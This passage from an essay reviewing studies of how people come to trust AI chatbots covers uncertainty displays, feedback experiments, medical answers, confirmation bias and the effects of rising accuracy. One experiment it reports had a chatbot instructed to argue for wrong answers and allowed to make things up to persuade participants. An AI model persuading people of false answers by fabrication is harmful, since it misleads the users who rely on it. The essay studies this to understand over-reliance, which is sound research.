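This is one of the clearest improvements in discrimination in any of these studies, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose a task on which the model's errors came with low probabilities, and they gave the model the right measurements from the second query onwards, so asking again nearly always helped. An error to which the model assigned a high probability would not be marked red. The colours had no clear effect on people's ratings of the tool's reliability (3.8 to 4.1 out of 5), so a study that measured only stated trust would have missed the benefit. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*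 (2026) reports that how finely a display breaks down the model's uncertainty also affects how much people rely on the model and check its answers.

### Do people learn which chatbots to trust?

Even if people can't judge a single answer, they might learn from experience that a chatbot is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people learn this only if someone tells them when the chatbot is wrong.

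Participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions, about half of them on physics. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5 and answered again. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the participant. In the fifth, the model argued against the participant's own answer to a question they had been unsure about. The table shows how often participants switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

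| Record in the first four conversations | Told the correct answer each time (123 people) | Not told (128 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

People relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, and feedback mostly gave them reasons to rely on it less. Four wrong answers in a row did not reduce their reliance unless they got feedback. Feedback reduced it a good deal, though most people still switched to the chatbot's answer.

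These were separate experiments, so Jones and colleagues ran a third, with 420 people, and randomly assigned who got feedback. This time, in the last conversation, the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence. With feedback, 67% of people gave up their correct answer if the chatbot had been right four times before, and 21% if it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

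People could judge the arguments themselves to some extent. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the chatbot had a track record, it sometimes disagreed with people on questions they had felt sure about. They then adopted its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, true arguments were no more persuasive than false ones. In the third experiment, some people saw only a one-line hint with no argument, and those who got no feedback followed false hints about as often as true ones. So an explanation can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but probably only if they know enough to assess it.

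The chatbot in these experiments was set up to persuade people and was allowed to make things up. An ordinary chatbot's mistakes might be easier to notice because it isn't designed to defend them. But participants were warned that the advisor might be wrong, and everyday users seldom find out quickly whether a chatbot's answer is right. They could check by opening a cited page.

### Trust in medical answers

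Feedback on medical answers may come late or be hard to interpret. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from the public that doctors had already answered on a website. Four physicians judged the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In one experiment, 96 people rated a selection of answers without knowing who had written them.

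| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness, out of 5 | Ease of understanding, out of 5 | Would follow the advice, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 | 3.68 |

People judged 95% of the better AI answers valid and 87% of the worse ones. At those rates, people in the worked example would accept 76 of the 80 right answers and about 17 of the 20 wrong ones, which is close to accepting everything. The differences in willingness to follow the advice were not significant.

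Clarity may partly explain the ratings. People found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', whether or not the AI was accurate, although the three sets of answers had similar lengths and readability scores. Some of the doctors' answers read like hurried notes, with typing errors and missing words. The study didn't vary clarity separately, so we can't be sure that clarity caused the higher trust.

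The claim that people trust AI "despite low accuracy" also depends on the physicians' ratings. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of the four physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so some may have been incomplete or debatable rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, while physicians who knew the source rated the AI's lower. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have deserved more trust than that label implies. GPT-3 is also far behind current models, so the study is more useful for learning how people judge medical answers than how good the answers are.

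### Agreement with what people already believe

Trust also depends on whether people like what an answer says. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw screenshots of answers to six political questions, such as whether gun laws should be stricter. GPT-4o had written the answers from a liberal, moderate or conservative point of view, each with either three citations or none. The analysis covered 66 people who called themselves liberal or conservative.

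On a seven-point scale, people trusted the chatbot's performance 0.55 points more when its answer matched their side's views than when it opposed them, and its morality (qualities such as honesty and good intentions) 0.97 points more. Moderate answers earned almost as much trust as matching ones, scoring 0.56 points above opposing answers for performance and 0.85 for morality. People seem to have penalized disagreement more than they rewarded agreement. Since these questions are largely about values, the experiment can't show whether the opposing answers deserved less trust.

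Citations made no significant difference to either kind of trust, even for answers that challenged people's views. Li and Aral also found that references had no significant effect on trust when the topic was gun control or immigration. But a study with 66 people probably couldn't detect an effect as small as the 0.09 points that Li and Aral found across all their topics.

The screenshots also come close to testing whether citations raise trust when nobody can click on them, which the earlier citation experiments didn't test. If citations raised trust just by making an answer look rigorous, they should have raised it in the screenshots too. The null result slightly favours the idea that people value the option to check, though strong political opinions could equally have hidden any effect.

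### When people trust good answers too little

Some people also trust good answers less because AI wrote them. In another experiment by Shekar and colleagues, 100 people read the same kinds of medical answers with a randomly chosen label. They trusted the accurate AI answers more when the label named a doctor as the source than when it named AI (p = 0.013) or a doctor assisted by AI (p = 0.01). The doctor label had no significant effect on trust in inaccurate AI answers, so labelling answers as AI did not clearly protect people from the bad ones.

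How much that lost trust matters depends on how good the answers are. In recent audits, the best systems got about 91% of factual questions right. At that level, a cue that raises acceptance of all answers equally is worthwhile unless accepting a wrong answer costs more than

0.91 / 0.09 ≈ 10

times as much as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for a drug dose but not for a trivia quiz. The higher trust that students placed in MuDoC could therefore be beneficial even without better discrimination, provided its answers are mostly right and the stakes are low.

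How much people should trust a chatbot also depends on how well they would do without it. When participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues overrode the model, they were right slightly less often than if they had kept its answer. An expert, or a student with the textbook open, has a better alternative and can be more sceptical.

### What happens as chatbots get better?

A more accurate model can improve users' calibration even if their expectations don't change. Someone who expects 90% of answers to be right is overconfident about a chatbot that gets 80% right, but well calibrated for one that gets 90% right. That person may still be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

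*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that rising accuracy creates a new danger, because people who see that a model is usually right assume each answer is right and stop checking. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but work by Jones and colleagues provides some support. When people received feedback, they were three times as likely to abandon a correct answer for the chatbot's wrong one if the chatbot had been right before.

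Less checking doesn't necessarily mean more harm. In the worked example, the chatbot is 80% accurate and users catch a quarter of its errors, so they accept 15 wrong answers out of every 100. If its accuracy rose to 95% and users stopped rejecting anything, they would accept only 5. Even with no rejections, they would accept fewer wrong answers than before at any accuracy above 85%.

This holds only if people keep asking the same number and kinds of questions. If they asked three times as many, they would again accept 15 errors, though they would also get far more right answers. They might also start using the chatbot for decisions they once took to a doctor or lawyer, where one mistake would do more harm than many wrong trivia answers.

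Skipping checks can also be sensible. Earlier, a check that would catch nine errors out of ten, each costing 20 minutes, was worth 1.8 minutes to a student who saw a 10% chance of error. If the chance falls to 1%, the check is worth

0.01 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.18 minutes,

or about 11 seconds. She should then check only when she can do it almost instantly or when much more depends on the answer.

The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. A weak model might give an acceleration of 12 metres per second squared for the two weights on the pulley, which the student could reject because it is greater than that of free fall. A better model might give 1.96 for a problem in which the pulley's mass matters. That answer would be right for the usual textbook problem, which ignores the pulley's mass, and a link to the page on pulleys would seem to confirm it. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted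 fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. If better models give fewer contradictory explanations, users will have that clue less often.

Rare errors are also hard to study. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, researchers would need about 2,000 answers to see how people react to 100 naturally occurring errors. Most experiments instead make around half of the answers wrong. Participants who notice this may become more suspicious than they would be at home, where the same chatbot has been right dozens of times in a row.
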